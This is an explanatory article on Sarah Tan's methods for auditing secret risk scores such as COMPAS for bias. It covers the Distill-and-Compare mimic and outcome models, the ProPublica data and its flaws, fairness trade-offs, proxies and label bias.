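# Sarah Tan's views on auditing algorithms for bias and fairness

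## Sarah Tan's work and the problem of auditing a secret score

Sarah Tan is a statistician who studies how to find bias in predictive models, including models whose owners keep them secret. Her best-known work on the subject concerns risk scores, which are numbers meant to predict a future outcome for a person, such as rearrest or default on a loan. Courts use them when deciding whom to release before trial, and lenders use them when deciding who gets credit. The people scored can rarely find out how their scores were produced. The scores come from black-box models, which outsiders cannot inspect, either because a company keeps them secret or because they are too complex to read. Anyone who wants to know whether a score is fair has to rely on whatever evidence is available outside the model.

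Questions of fairness mostly concern protected features. These are traits, such as race or sex, where the law restricts unequal treatment or most people think it is wrong.

### COMPAS and the Broward County records

The standard example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by the US company Northpointe, now called equivant. It rates a defendant's risk of recidivism, or reoffending, from 1 to 10. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organization ProPublica, describes the case of a Wisconsin man who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. He had agreed to a plea deal, and the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. The judge, who had seen that COMPAS put the man at high risk of future violence, threw out the deal and imposed two years in state prison.

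Northpointe told the reporters that its formula included factors such as education and employment, but it withheld the calculations as proprietary. Its questionnaire had 137 items, and race was not one of them. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* later objected that most of the 137 items measure a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. So outsiders did not have the formula and could not be sure which items it used.

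The reporters got around this by requesting the scores from a customer, Broward County, instead of the vendor. Florida has strong open-records laws, and the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to hold people before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a public records request to the county sheriff produced scores for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The team kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, matched them by name and date of birth to the county clerk's criminal records, and added jail and prison records. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 percent had errors. The resulting data include each person's scores, age, sex, race as the sheriff recorded it, criminal history, current charge, and whether they were arrested again within two years.

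In the best-known part of the analysis, the reporters treated any score above "low", meaning 5 or more, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They then compared the predictions with what happened to 7,214 people.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share scored higher risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those who reoffended, share scored low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
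| Of those scored higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share who reoffended overall | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica's charge of bias rests on the top two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be labeled higher risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have been labeled lower risk. Northpointe's defense rests on the third row. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the finding and faults the reporters for choosing statistics that ignore differences in the groups' base rates (the share of each group that reoffends). The company prefers predictive parity, which requires that the same share of people labeled high risk go on to reoffend whatever their race, and COMPAS comes close to meeting it.

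Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two sides could read the same data so differently. Four quantities are locked together by arithmetic:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

Here $p$ is the base rate. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labeled high risk (the first row of the table). FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders wrongly labeled low risk (the second row). PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk people who do reoffend (the third row). If a score has a PPV of 60 percent and an FNR of 35 percent for both groups, base rates of 51 and 39 percent give false positive rates of 45 and 28 percent. A more accurate score, with a PPV of 80 percent and the same FNR for both groups, would narrow that gap, giving rates of about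 17 and 10 percent. But as long as there are any false positives, a designer could close the gap completely only by making the false negative rates unequal or giving up predictive parity. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) reached a similar result for scores without a cutoff. Its three fairness conditions hold together only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

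*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides of the dispute were right because they were measuring different things. That is mathematically correct, but it doesn't settle which measure a court should care about. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. When a high score brings a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates mean that harmless people in one group bear more of the punishment.

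Both camps were also arguing about the score's results. Error rates and predictive parity don't measure how much a given age or number of prior arrests moves the score. ProPublica came closer to measuring this with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. It estimated that black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, with criminal history, age, sex and later reoffending held fixed. It also estimated that women were 19 percent more likely than men to get a higher score with the other factors held fixed, which surprised the reporters because women reoffended less.

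The Broward data became a standard test bed for fairness research, but they have defects. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had removed people with less than two years of follow-up only if those people had not reoffended. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the data and raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Removing the extra cases doesn't change the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and it barely changes the false negative rate, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But anyone who uses the uncorrected file to train a model to predict reoffending will be training it on data with the inflated rate.

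A deeper problem is that the file records arrests, not crimes, and as Criminal Justice Datasheets notes, it covers only charges within the county. If police arrest black residents more readily for the same conduct, the outcome used to check COMPAS is itself skewed. Researchers call this label bias. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) still uses two-year rearrest as a proxy for recidivism, but calls that choice "highly qualified".

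### What an auditor gets to see

ProPublica had only a file of past cases and no way to run a new one. An auditor who can query the model is much better placed, because they can submit an invented defendant, change only the sex, and see whether the score changes. An auditor with full internal access also has the model's code and training data, so they can retrain the model without a feature and compare the results.

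When Tan, Caruana and colleagues wrote *Distill-and-Compare* (2017), most published methods for auditing risk scores assumed that the auditor could query or retrain the model. Tan and her colleagues argued that auditors more realistically have only records, since companies often refuse unrestricted querying and seldom release a model or its training data. They called these records audit data, which consist of people's features, the scores they received and what later happened to them. The audit data may not be the data the company used to build its model, and they may lack some of the features the model uses. The paper allowed for both complications, which probably apply to Broward County.

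Internal auditors work for the organization that built or runs the model, and they usually have full access. External auditors, such as journalists, academics and civil society groups, usually have records at best, though some products let them send queries. This distinction can be unclear in practice, since a county that buys COMPAS runs it every day, but its staff may know no more about the formula than the reporters behind *Machine Bias* (2016) did. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) still cited COMPAS as a failure of auditability because defendants and independent experts cannot fully examine the basis of a score.

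Evaluators with better access to a score don't necessarily check it for racial disparities. In 2009, Northpointe's founder and two colleagues published a validation study that put the COMPAS score's accuracy at 67 percent for black men and 69 percent for white men. As Angwin and colleagues point out, the study did not examine whether one group was more likely to be wrongly labeled high risk. New York State evaluated COMPAS on more than 16,000 probationers in 2012 and did not look at race. The external auditors who found the disparity had far less to work with.

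In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a rule that requires employers to have an independent auditor test any automated hiring tools they use for bias by race and sex. The rule covers hiring and promotion, so it does not help defendants or borrowers.

### Tan's career and public record

Tan came to the subject through statistics and public policy. She worked with New York City's health department and public hospital system, earned a PhD in statistics at Cornell and spent summers at Microsoft Research. After her PhD she joined Facebook's Core Data Science group and later moved to its Responsible AI team. Regulatable ML (2023), the website of a workshop she helped organize, lists her at Cambia Health and Cornell. Salesforce's *Sarah Tan*, a staff biography, gives her current post as Director of Responsible AI at Salesforce, although its heading reads "Researcher Principal". She is also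 a visiting scientist at Cornell. She co-founded the Trustworthy ML Initiative, which Khipu's *Sara Hooker*, a profile of another co-founder, describes as a forum and seminar series.

Tan developed the audit method during an internship at Microsoft Research, with Rich Caruana of Microsoft, Giles Hooker of Cornell and Yin Lou of Ant Financial. It compares two readable models, one that imitates the secret score and one that predicts the real outcomes. The work soon drew press attention. Gallagher (2017), in *New Research Aims to Solve the Problem of AI Bias*, presented it as a possible way to examine algorithms that companies refuse to explain.

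Most of Tan's published views on auditing appear in papers with several authors, so they belong to Tan and her co-authors together. The main exception is *Interpretable Approaches to Detect Bias in Black-Box Models* (Tan, 2018), a two-page statement of her dissertation plans. Her news page, *Older News*, also lists a 2019 talk on risk scoring models in healthcare and many other appearances, but it gives only their topics and venues, which are not enough to support a claim about what she thinks.

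The evidence for Tan's views on regulation also comes from joint work. She helped organize Regulatable ML, a workshop on the gap between machine learning research and the rules governments write for it, at the 2023 and 2024 editions of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In Regulatable ML's *Call for Papers* (2024), the organizers wrote that turning policies into algorithms is "highly non-trivial" and that regulatory principles such as fairness, explainability and privacy may conflict with one another. For example, an auditor checking for racial bias needs to know people's race, but a strict privacy rule might forbid anyone to collect it. The workshop ran again in 2025, with Caruana on a panel listed in NeurIPS's *The AI Wars* (2025). Regulatable ML's *Call for Papers* (2025) asked for work on independent third-party audits and "safety labels" for AI systems, but it names no organizers,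 so it is not evidence of Tan's own position.

### Generalized additive models

Tan's audits depend on a type of model that a person can read, the generalized additive model or GAM. Its prediction is a sum of separate curves, one per feature. Take a GAM that predicts a score on the ten-point COMPAS scale from two features, age and number of prior arrests, with numbers invented for the purpose:

$$\text{score} = h_0 + h_1(\text{age}) + h_2(\text{priors})$$

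The starting value $h_0$ is 4. The age curve adds 2 points at age 22 and subtracts 1.5 at age 50. The priors curve adds 1 point for three arrests. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests therefore gets 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and a 50-year-old with the same record gets 3.5. A feature contribution is the amount that one feature adds or subtracts at a given value, so the contribution of age at 22 is 2 points. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as rearrest, the model adds up the contributions on the log-odds scale and converts the total to a probability.

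An ordinary linear regression would fit the effect of age with a straight line. A GAM fits a curve that can rise, flatten or drop with the data, and the auditor can still plot it. But a plain GAM adds the same 1 point for three prior arrests at any age, so it can't capture the difference if those arrests matter more for the young. The version that Tan and colleagues use, called iGAM, can include a term for a pair of features, $h_{12}(\text{age}, \text{priors})$. That term might add another half point for the 22-year-old with three arrests and nothing for the 50-year-old.

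Because a GAM is a sum of terms, an auditor can easily compare two GAMs built on the same features and the same scale. Subtracting one model's age curve from the other's, for example, shows the ages at which the models disagree. There is no obvious way to do this with two neural networks, or even two decision trees.

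## Auditing a score without access to the model

An auditor can run Distill-and-Compare on a file of past cases like Broward County's, without anything from the company that owns the score. Part of the name comes from model distillation, in which engineers run many examples through a large, slow model, then train a small, fast copy to reproduce its answers. Tan and colleagues saw that with a file of past scores, the first step is already done. The company has scored thousands of people with its secret model, so the auditor only has to train the copy.

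### Two models and a subtraction

The copy is the mimic model, a transparent model that takes the features in the audit data and tries to reproduce the scores. Training searches for the curves that make this quantity as small as possible:

$$L = \frac{(s_1-\hat{s}_1)^2 + (s_2-\hat{s}_2)^2 + \dots + (s_n-\hat{s}_n)^2}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people, $s_1$ is the score the first person received, and $\hat{s}_1$ is the mimic's estimate of that score from the person's features. The quantity is the average squared error, so one error of 4 points counts as much as sixteen errors of 1 point.

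A good mimic shows how the score changes with each feature, but not whether it should change that way. Suppose the mimic adds 1 point for three prior arrests. Some increase is reasonable, because people with three prior arrests do get arrested again more often. To find out how much is reasonable, the auditor trains an outcome model on the same people and features to predict what actually happened to them. If the outcome model adds only 0.4 points on the same scale, the score adds 0.6 points more for three prior arrests than the recorded outcomes support.

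Both models have to be of the same kind, or a difference caused by the modeling method could be mistaken for a real one. It also has to be possible to subtract a feature's effect in one model from its effect in the other. Decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, don't allow this. One tree might begin with whether a person is under 25, while another begins with prior arrests and uses age only if there are more than two. The two trees could make nearly identical predictions, yet neither contains a single "effect of age" to subtract. In a GAM, each feature has its own curve, which can be subtracted. Tan and colleagues use iGAM, which builds each curve out of many small trees and centers it so that the curves in both models have a comparable zero point.

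The different scales are another obstacle. COMPAS runs from 1 to 10 and the outcome model works in log-odds, so subtracting one from the other makes sense only if a step on one scale always corresponds to the same step on the other. When Tan and colleagues plotted outcomes against scores, the line was roughly straight for COMPAS. For a Chicago police score, it was nearly flat below 350 and then rose sharply, so a 50-point difference corresponded to a much larger change in outcomes at high scores than at low ones. The score's makers may have stretched the part of the scale they cared about, or they may have built the score on a different population.

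Tan and colleagues fix this by calibration. They adjust the score with an increasing curve so that it matches the outcomes, and then train the mimic on the adjusted score. This assumes that the original score was well calibrated, meaning that its numbers matched real risks. If a company's score exaggerates the risk of everyone near the top of the scale, calibration removes the exaggeration before the comparison. The audit can then find only errors that affect some kinds of people more than others.

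With both models on one scale, the auditor takes the difference for each feature $i$ at each value $x_i$:

$$d_i(x_i) = h_i^{\text{mimic}}(x_i) - h_i^{\text{outcome}}(x_i)$$

A positive number means that the score assigns more risk to people with that value than the outcomes support. To find out whether a gap could be noise, the auditor retrains both models many times on different random splits of the data and sees how much the curves move. The 95 percent confidence interval is

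$$d_i(x_i) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\text{Var}(h_i^{\text{mimic}})+\text{Var}(h_i^{\text{outcome}})-2\,\text{Cov}(h_i^{\text{mimic}},h_i^{\text{outcome}})}$$

The last term is needed because the two models share their training data. An unusual sample may shift both curves in the same direction, and that shared shift cancels in the subtraction. If the interval excludes zero, the auditor treats the gap as real. The variance estimate tends to be too high, which makes false alarms rarer. But each interval covers a single value, such as age 50, and not the whole age curve, so an auditor who checks fifty ages one by one should still expect an occasional gap due to chance.

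### Checks against known answers

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on a score whose formula they knew. Other researchers had proposed a simple score for the chance that a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 point if the officer also noticed signs of criminal activity, and 1 point for a bulge in the clothing. Tan and colleagues calculated this score for 126,457 stops from 2012, each with 40 features, and trained a mimic to predict it. The mimic recovered the coefficients 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a coefficient of zero. This was a very easy test, though, because the score is a sum of separate terms and the data included every feature it uses. An ordinary linear model reproduced the score just as well.

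The Chicago score was harder to audit because a real agency had built it and its formula was unknown. It rated people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The city's data had 16 features, and the police said their model used 8 of them. Tan and colleagues gave the mimic all 16. It put weight on those 8 and almost none on the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model did put weight on the others, so the mimic's curves for them were not flat simply because those features carried no information about shootings.

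That test compared its results with the police department's own statement, which outsiders could not verify. iGAM was also an imperfect mimic. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and can capture more complicated patterns, matched the Chicago scores more closely, so the real formula probably contained something that a sum of curves misses.

For Lending Club, an online lender that grades its loans from A1 to G5, Tan and colleagues had no known answer to check their results against. They used loans from 2007 to 2011 that had already ended and examined how pairs of features interacted. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later ones. This effect was much weaker in the mimic model. They suggested that Lending Club may have updated its score slowly as conditions changed.

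Hindsight could produce the same gap, because the outcome model learns from defaults that happened after the company had graded the loans. Even a lender that updated its score every week could not have used them. The comparison shows that the grades understated a risk, but not whether the company had the evidence in time.

### Testing for missing features

The audit works best when the auditor's data include the features that the score uses. Tan and colleagues devised a test for whether they do. Suppose a score uses answers about drug use, the auditor's data lack them, and drug users are rearrested more often. The mimic will tend to underestimate drug users' scores, and the outcome model will tend to underestimate their chance of rearrest. Both will tend to overestimate for non-users, so the two models' errors will be positively correlated. If the errors are uncorrelated, the data probably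 aren't missing any important feature that both affects the score and predicts the outcome.

| Score | Scale | Typical error of iGAM mimic | Typical error of random forest mimic | Correlation between the two models' errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.01 | 2.02 | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Lending Club | 2–36 | 2.60 | 2.48 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| Chicago police | 0–500 | 17.2 | 14.0 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
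| Stop-and-frisk | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

The typical error in the table is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. A lower RMSE means higher fidelity. The correlations are Pearson correlations, and two other measures of correlation gave similar results. Only the correlation for COMPAS is clearly different from zero.

The test can miss a penalty for a feature that has no bearing on the outcome, which is what a fairness auditor would most want to find. If the auditor's data lacks that feature, the mimic gets worse but the outcome model doesn't, so their errors don't correlate and the test detects no problem. The only warning would be the mimic's poor fit.

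### Why COMPAS is the hardest case

The COMPAS mimic fits badly too. Its typical error is 2 points, or about 22 percent of the range from 1 to 10, compared with 8 percent of the scale for Lending Club and 3 percent for Chicago. An error that large can turn a 4, which counts as low risk, into a 6, which doesn't. More flexible models barely reduced the error, which was 2.11 points for a linear model and 2.00 for iGAM with pairs of features added.

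More data barely helped either. Tan and colleagues found about 3,000 more people in ProPublica's files who had scores but no recorded outcomes. Training a mimic doesn't require outcomes, so they added these people to the training data, and the error fell from 2.0 to 1.98. When they cut the training data to 1,000 people, the error rose only to 2.1. They concluded that missing features were a bigger problem than sample size.

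The missing information is probably defendants' answers to the questionnaire, which the software uses to compute the scores, as ProPublica explained. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, used the company's documentation to count the items an outsider could reconstruct. After adding probation records from the county clerk, they had all 4 items on criminal involvement, but still none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. That gave them 4 of the 26 items in the general recidivism score, plus age.

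This affects how far the COMPAS findings can be trusted. For the number of prior arrests, the mimic and the outcome model agreed over most of the range, which suggests that COMPAS raises its scores for prior arrests about as much as the outcomes support. Tan and colleagues took this agreement as a reason to trust the mimic, and therefore to take seriously its disagreements with the outcome model on features including race, age and sex. The agreement gives only a little support, since a mimic could be right about one feature and wrong about another.

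Rudin and colleagues concluded instead that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history. They estimated how much of each score was due to age, subtracted it, and tried to predict the remainder from defendants' records, but the predictions were poor. They thought Tan and colleagues had probably chosen the right form of model, a sum of separate terms, but called the analysis "not valid" because so many features were unmeasured. For example, if people with long records also tend to report drug problems, the mimic will attribute points to their prior arrests that came from their answers about drugs.

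This objection is very strong against anyone who reads the mimic's curves as a picture of the COMPAS formula. It is weaker against the subtraction, because the outcome model has the same flaw. Suppose the score gives a missing answer the weight $a$, while its real effect on the outcome is $b$. Let $m(x)$ be the average value of the missing answer among people who have the value $x$ on some feature the auditor can see. The mimic's curve then absorbs roughly $a \cdot m(x)$ and the outcome model's curve roughly $b \cdot m(x)$, which leaves

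$$\text{measured gap} \approx \text{true gap} + (a-b)\,m(x)$$

If the company weighted the missing answer about right, $a$ and $b$ are close and the errors cancel, even though both curves are wrong. If it weighted the answer too heavily, the auditor will attribute an effect of the drug questions to prior arrests. Outsiders don't know $a$, so they can't tell which happened with COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues have a similar problem. Their estimate of the age effect assumes that at almost every age the file includes someone with the lowest possible risk on every part of the questionnaire, and they acknowledge that they can't verify their hypotheses.

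So the method is weakest on the score that made it known. The Chicago and Lending Club audits have far better fidelity and show no sign that important features are missing.

### How much access an audit needs

Many researchers think outsiders need more access than this. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that an auditor needs at least black-box access, which here means the auditor can submit their own inputs and see the outputs. Tan and colleagues had less access than that, as do many auditors working under New York City's hiring rule, because those audits use historical records.

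Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that even queries are not enough. They want auditors to have white-box access, which covers a model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data, source code and the results of internal tests. Recent proposals for the largest general-purpose models also favor access beyond queries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats queries as a minimum and expects deeper access to become increasingly important. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access, and the lowest, queries plus minimal information, provides only "basic external assurance".

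Part of this argument doesn't apply to risk scores. Casper and colleagues worry that an auditor could miss rare inputs that make a language model misbehave, because the number of possible prompts is practically endless. A risk score uses a few dozen answers about a person, and a file of real cases covers the common combinations, though not the unusual ones. Casper and colleagues also warn that black-box results depend on which queries the auditor thinks of, and that developers who know the tests can adjust a model to pass them. Records have an advantage over queries here. Broward County's defendants were scored in 2013 and 2014, before ProPublica asked for the scores, so nobody could have tuned them for the audit.

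Casper and colleagues argue that explanations built from outside a model often fail to identify what causes its output, and this applies fully to an auditor who has only records. Such an auditor can't change one feature and hold everything else fixed, which is why missing features are such a serious problem. The auditor also can't examine the parts of the system separately. Rudin and colleagues, for example, found a defendant with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had received a violence score of 1, the lowest possible. They couldn't tell whether someone had mistyped the record, the software had miscalculated, or the formula was working as designed.

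For a score like COMPAS, the list of inputs and each person's answers would probably be the most useful extra access for an auditor, more useful than the code. The county or equivant could provide these without revealing the formula. The answers are sensitive, but Casper and colleagues point to confidentiality agreements and secure rooms on the company's premises, which other industries already use.

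In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access helps with different auditing tasks. For the fairness task, they trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and had simulated auditors estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had enough computing power, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Internals helped less because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so it can be estimated from the outputs alone. The simulated auditors drew their queries from a fixed pool instead of designing them, much like someone working from a file of records.

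This is good evidence that outsiders can measure a disparity, as ProPublica did. It is less informative about Distill-and-Compare, which is meant to identify the features behind a disparity. The classifiers had only five inputs, all visible to the auditors, so the experiment left out the main difficulty with COMPAS.

Records of scores are also more informative than records of decisions, at least for some questions. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) simulated auditors who examine one case at a time and stop once they have enough evidence. When the auditors checked whether two groups were approved at similar rates, seeing scores instead of yes-or-no decisions could greatly reduce the number of cases they needed. Scores helped less reliably when they checked whether people who deserved approval got it equally often in both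 groups. Audits often ended without a verdict when the gap between groups was close to the permitted limit.

The case for outside methods is partly practical. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that companies are disclosing less as they compete, which makes such methods more desirable. Limited access was also Tan and colleagues' starting point in 2017. A records-only audit has known weaknesses, but it is often the only independent audit anyone can do.

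Such an audit depends on honest records. Goyal and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however much data they had, and seeing the raw scores helped only a little. So it matters who supplies the data. ProPublica got its COMPAS scores from the county sheriff, who had no formula to protect, but Lending Club supplied its own data.

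## Protected features, proxies and what counts as bias

Tan, Caruana and colleagues argued that deleting race from a model leaves the bias in place and makes it harder to see. They made this argument in *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, an early version of the Distill-and-Compare paper, and repeated it almost unchanged in the final version. They were rejecting the kind of defense made for COMPAS, which its defenders have called race-blind because race is not one of its inputs.

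### Why deleting race doesn't remove the bias

The argument runs as follows:

1. Racial bias in a data set is probably in the labels, the recorded outcomes that the model learns to predict. Deleting race from the inputs doesn't change the labels.
2. Other features correlate with race, alone or in combination. Tan and colleagues mention income, education and employment.
3. Training rewards a model for matching the recorded outcomes. If those outcomes are biased, the model matches them better by using the correlated features as proxies for race, so it relearns the bias.
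4. The bias is now spread across many features instead of being concentrated in one, which makes it harder to detect and to correct.

Tan and colleagues concluded that deleting race mainly benefits the model's owner, who can then incorrectly claim that the model is unbiased. Because deleting race doesn't make a model unbiased, they put race and sex into both the mimic model and the outcome model, even when the score itself doesn't use them.

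The claim about proxies is the hardest to dispute, and new evidence from California supports it. A 2022 state law requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from police reports with race, names and skin color blacked out. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested how well a model could still predict the arrested person's race from such reports. Also blacking out locations and other physical descriptions, which the law leaves in, removed 43.1 percent of the remaining signal about race, leaving more than half.

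The strength of the claim about labels depends on the offense. According to surveys cited by Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that policing explains little of the racial difference in arrests. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) describes earlier research that treated violent arrests as an almost unbiased measure, but says it is unclear whether rearrest reliably indicates reoffending. The claim is therefore strongest for scores that count any rearrest, however minor.

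Deleting a feature can sometimes help. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives the example of two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because crimes there are more likely to lead to arrest. If neighborhood itself has little effect on behavior, that person is also less likely to reoffend, yet more likely to be rearrested. A model trained on arrests will wrongly rate that person as higher risk if it includes neighborhood, and will predict crime better without it.

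They found a similar effect in health data, where a model predicted patients' future costs to identify those with the greatest medical needs. With past costs, race, sex and age removed from its inputs, the model identified more high-need patients, and more Black patients, at every program size. The experiment removed all of these features together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of race. But it shows that leaving out a group of features that includes protected ones can make a deployed model both fairer and more accurate.

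Tan and colleagues' case for including race is stronger in an audit. The mimic model isn't used to decide whether anyone goes to jail, and an auditor who leaves race out has no race curve to examine.

### What a flat race curve means

In the mimic model, a flat race curve means that race adds nothing to the predicted score. Tan and colleagues took a flat curve as an indication that the score does not use race and is not racially biased. An example with invented numbers shows how both inferences can fail.

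Suppose a score adds 2 points for low income, the outcomes justify only 1 point, and nothing else affects the score or the outcomes. If 60 percent of people in group A and 30 percent in group B have low incomes, the groups' average scores differ by 2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.6 points. The outcomes justify 1 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.3 points of that difference.

| | Mimic model | Outcome model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
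| Income recorded: effect of low income | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Income recorded: effect of being in group A instead of B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income missing: effect of being in group A instead of B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

When the audit data include income, the mimic attributes all the points to income and the race curve is flat. An auditor who looks only at race will find no bias in a score that gives group A an unjustified 0.3 points more than group B on average. The excess appears on the income curve, but the auditor has to know that income and race are correlated to see which group it hurts.

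When income is missing, its effect shows up in the race curve instead. In this example, the gap of 0.3 is now exactly the unjustified difference between the groups, so it measures the disparity more directly than when income is included. But the curve also makes it look as if the score uses race, which it doesn't.

A flat curve can also hide a problem when the outcome model's curve isn't flat. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores sex will overestimate women's risk. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes that some jurisdictions use separate risk models for women and men. A mimic of a score that ignores sex would have a flat sex curve, while the outcome model would subtract points for women. So an auditor should at least compare the two curves instead of checking whether the mimic's is flat. But this comparison still misses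 the problem in the income example when income is recorded, because both race curves are zero.

Statisticians who study discrimination call this included-variable bias. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have shown a smaller racial disparity, because it would have treated the unjustified requirement as a legitimate explanation.

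Jung and colleagues also simulated police searches based on New York's stop-and-frisk records. The simulated officers ignored race but relied on factors that poorly predicted whether someone had a weapon. At the same level of risk, the odds of a search were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians. A regression that controlled for every recorded feature showed almost no disparity, which correctly reflected that the officers ignored race but hid the unjustified effect of their decisions on Black and Hispanic pedestrians.

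Their remedy is to estimate each person's risk from all the available features, including race, and compare how people with the same risk are treated. An auditor could do the same with scores. Suppose the score in the income example also adds 1 point for a prior arrest, which the outcomes fully justify. A poor person with no arrests and a better-off person with one arrest now have the same risk, but the first gets 2 points and the second gets 1. If half of each group has an arrest, whatever their income, people at this level of risk average 1.6 points in group A and 1.3 in group B. The comparison reveals the disparity even though income is in the data. The method depends on good estimates of risk, so important missing features can distort it too.

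### The COMPAS findings on race

In the early version, Tan and colleagues compared the two models on 6,172 people from the Broward County file, using six features. The mimic rated Black defendants as riskier than the outcome model did, and white defendants as less risky. It also rated Native Americans as high risk although their outcomes indicated relatively low risk, but that result must rest on very few people, since a random sample of 1,000 defendants from the same county contained only one Native American. The mimic also rated women as riskier than their outcomes warranted.

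The two versions describe such results differently. In the early one, Tan and colleagues define "no bias" as a protected feature contributing equally to the score and to the outcome, so they conclude that COMPAS "is biased for some age and race groups". In the final version, they report that the score disagrees with the outcomes for those groups, and they list possible explanations other than bias. They also dropped "Detecting Bias" from the title. They don't comment on the change, and they still use the word "bias" when they discuss deleted features. The later wording fits the evidence better, because the method measures a difference between two curves, and calling that difference bias requires a judgment about its cause and about whether the recorded outcomes are a fair standard.

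For COMPAS, the missing questionnaire answers are an obvious alternative explanation for the gap, because Rudin and colleagues believe that the answers on work, education and drug use are highly correlated with race. The effect of those answers could therefore appear as an effect of race, as the effect of income does in the illustration. The gap would then still point to a real disparity, but one caused by how COMPAS weighs those answers rather than by any use of race itself.

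Rudin and colleagues hypothesized that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. ProPublica had found a clear race effect, but its regression sorted ages into three broad bands. A poor fit for age can create a false race effect because Black defendants in the data are younger on average. This criticism doesn't apply to Tan and colleagues' models, which fit a flexible curve for age.

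Rudin and colleagues' other evidence is that knowing race barely helps to predict the part of the score that age doesn't explain. In their linear model, adding race reduced the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562 points on the raw score, before COMPAS converts it to the scale from 1 to 10. Race may help an auditor this little in predicting any one person's score even if average scores differ noticeably between groups. If two equally large groups differ by 0.22 points on average, which is almost 40 percent of the typical error, adding group membership reduces the error by about as much as adding race did in their model.

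### Bias that the score and the outcomes share

A more basic limit on the comparison comes from its standard, the recorded outcomes. Let $t$ be the true difference in risk between two groups, $b$ the extra difference that biased policing adds to the arrest records, and $e$ any further difference that the score adds. The audit then measures

$$\text{gap} = (t+b+e)-(t+b) = e$$

The policing bias $b$ is in both models, so it cancels. Suppose 40 percent of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest three quarters of the reoffenders in group A and half of those in group B. The rearrest rates are then 30 and 20 percent. A score that predicts these rates passes the audit, even though it rates group A as riskier when both groups reoffend at the same rate. The audit fails a score that correctly gives both groups the same risk, because that score appears to favor group A by 10 percentage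 points.

Including race in the outcome model doesn't solve this, because the model then learns the effect of biased policing more precisely and the audit treats that effect as justified. Tan and colleagues recognized the problem in the early version, where they wrote that COMPAS seemed even more biased against Black defendants than the "(potentially biased) training data" warranted.

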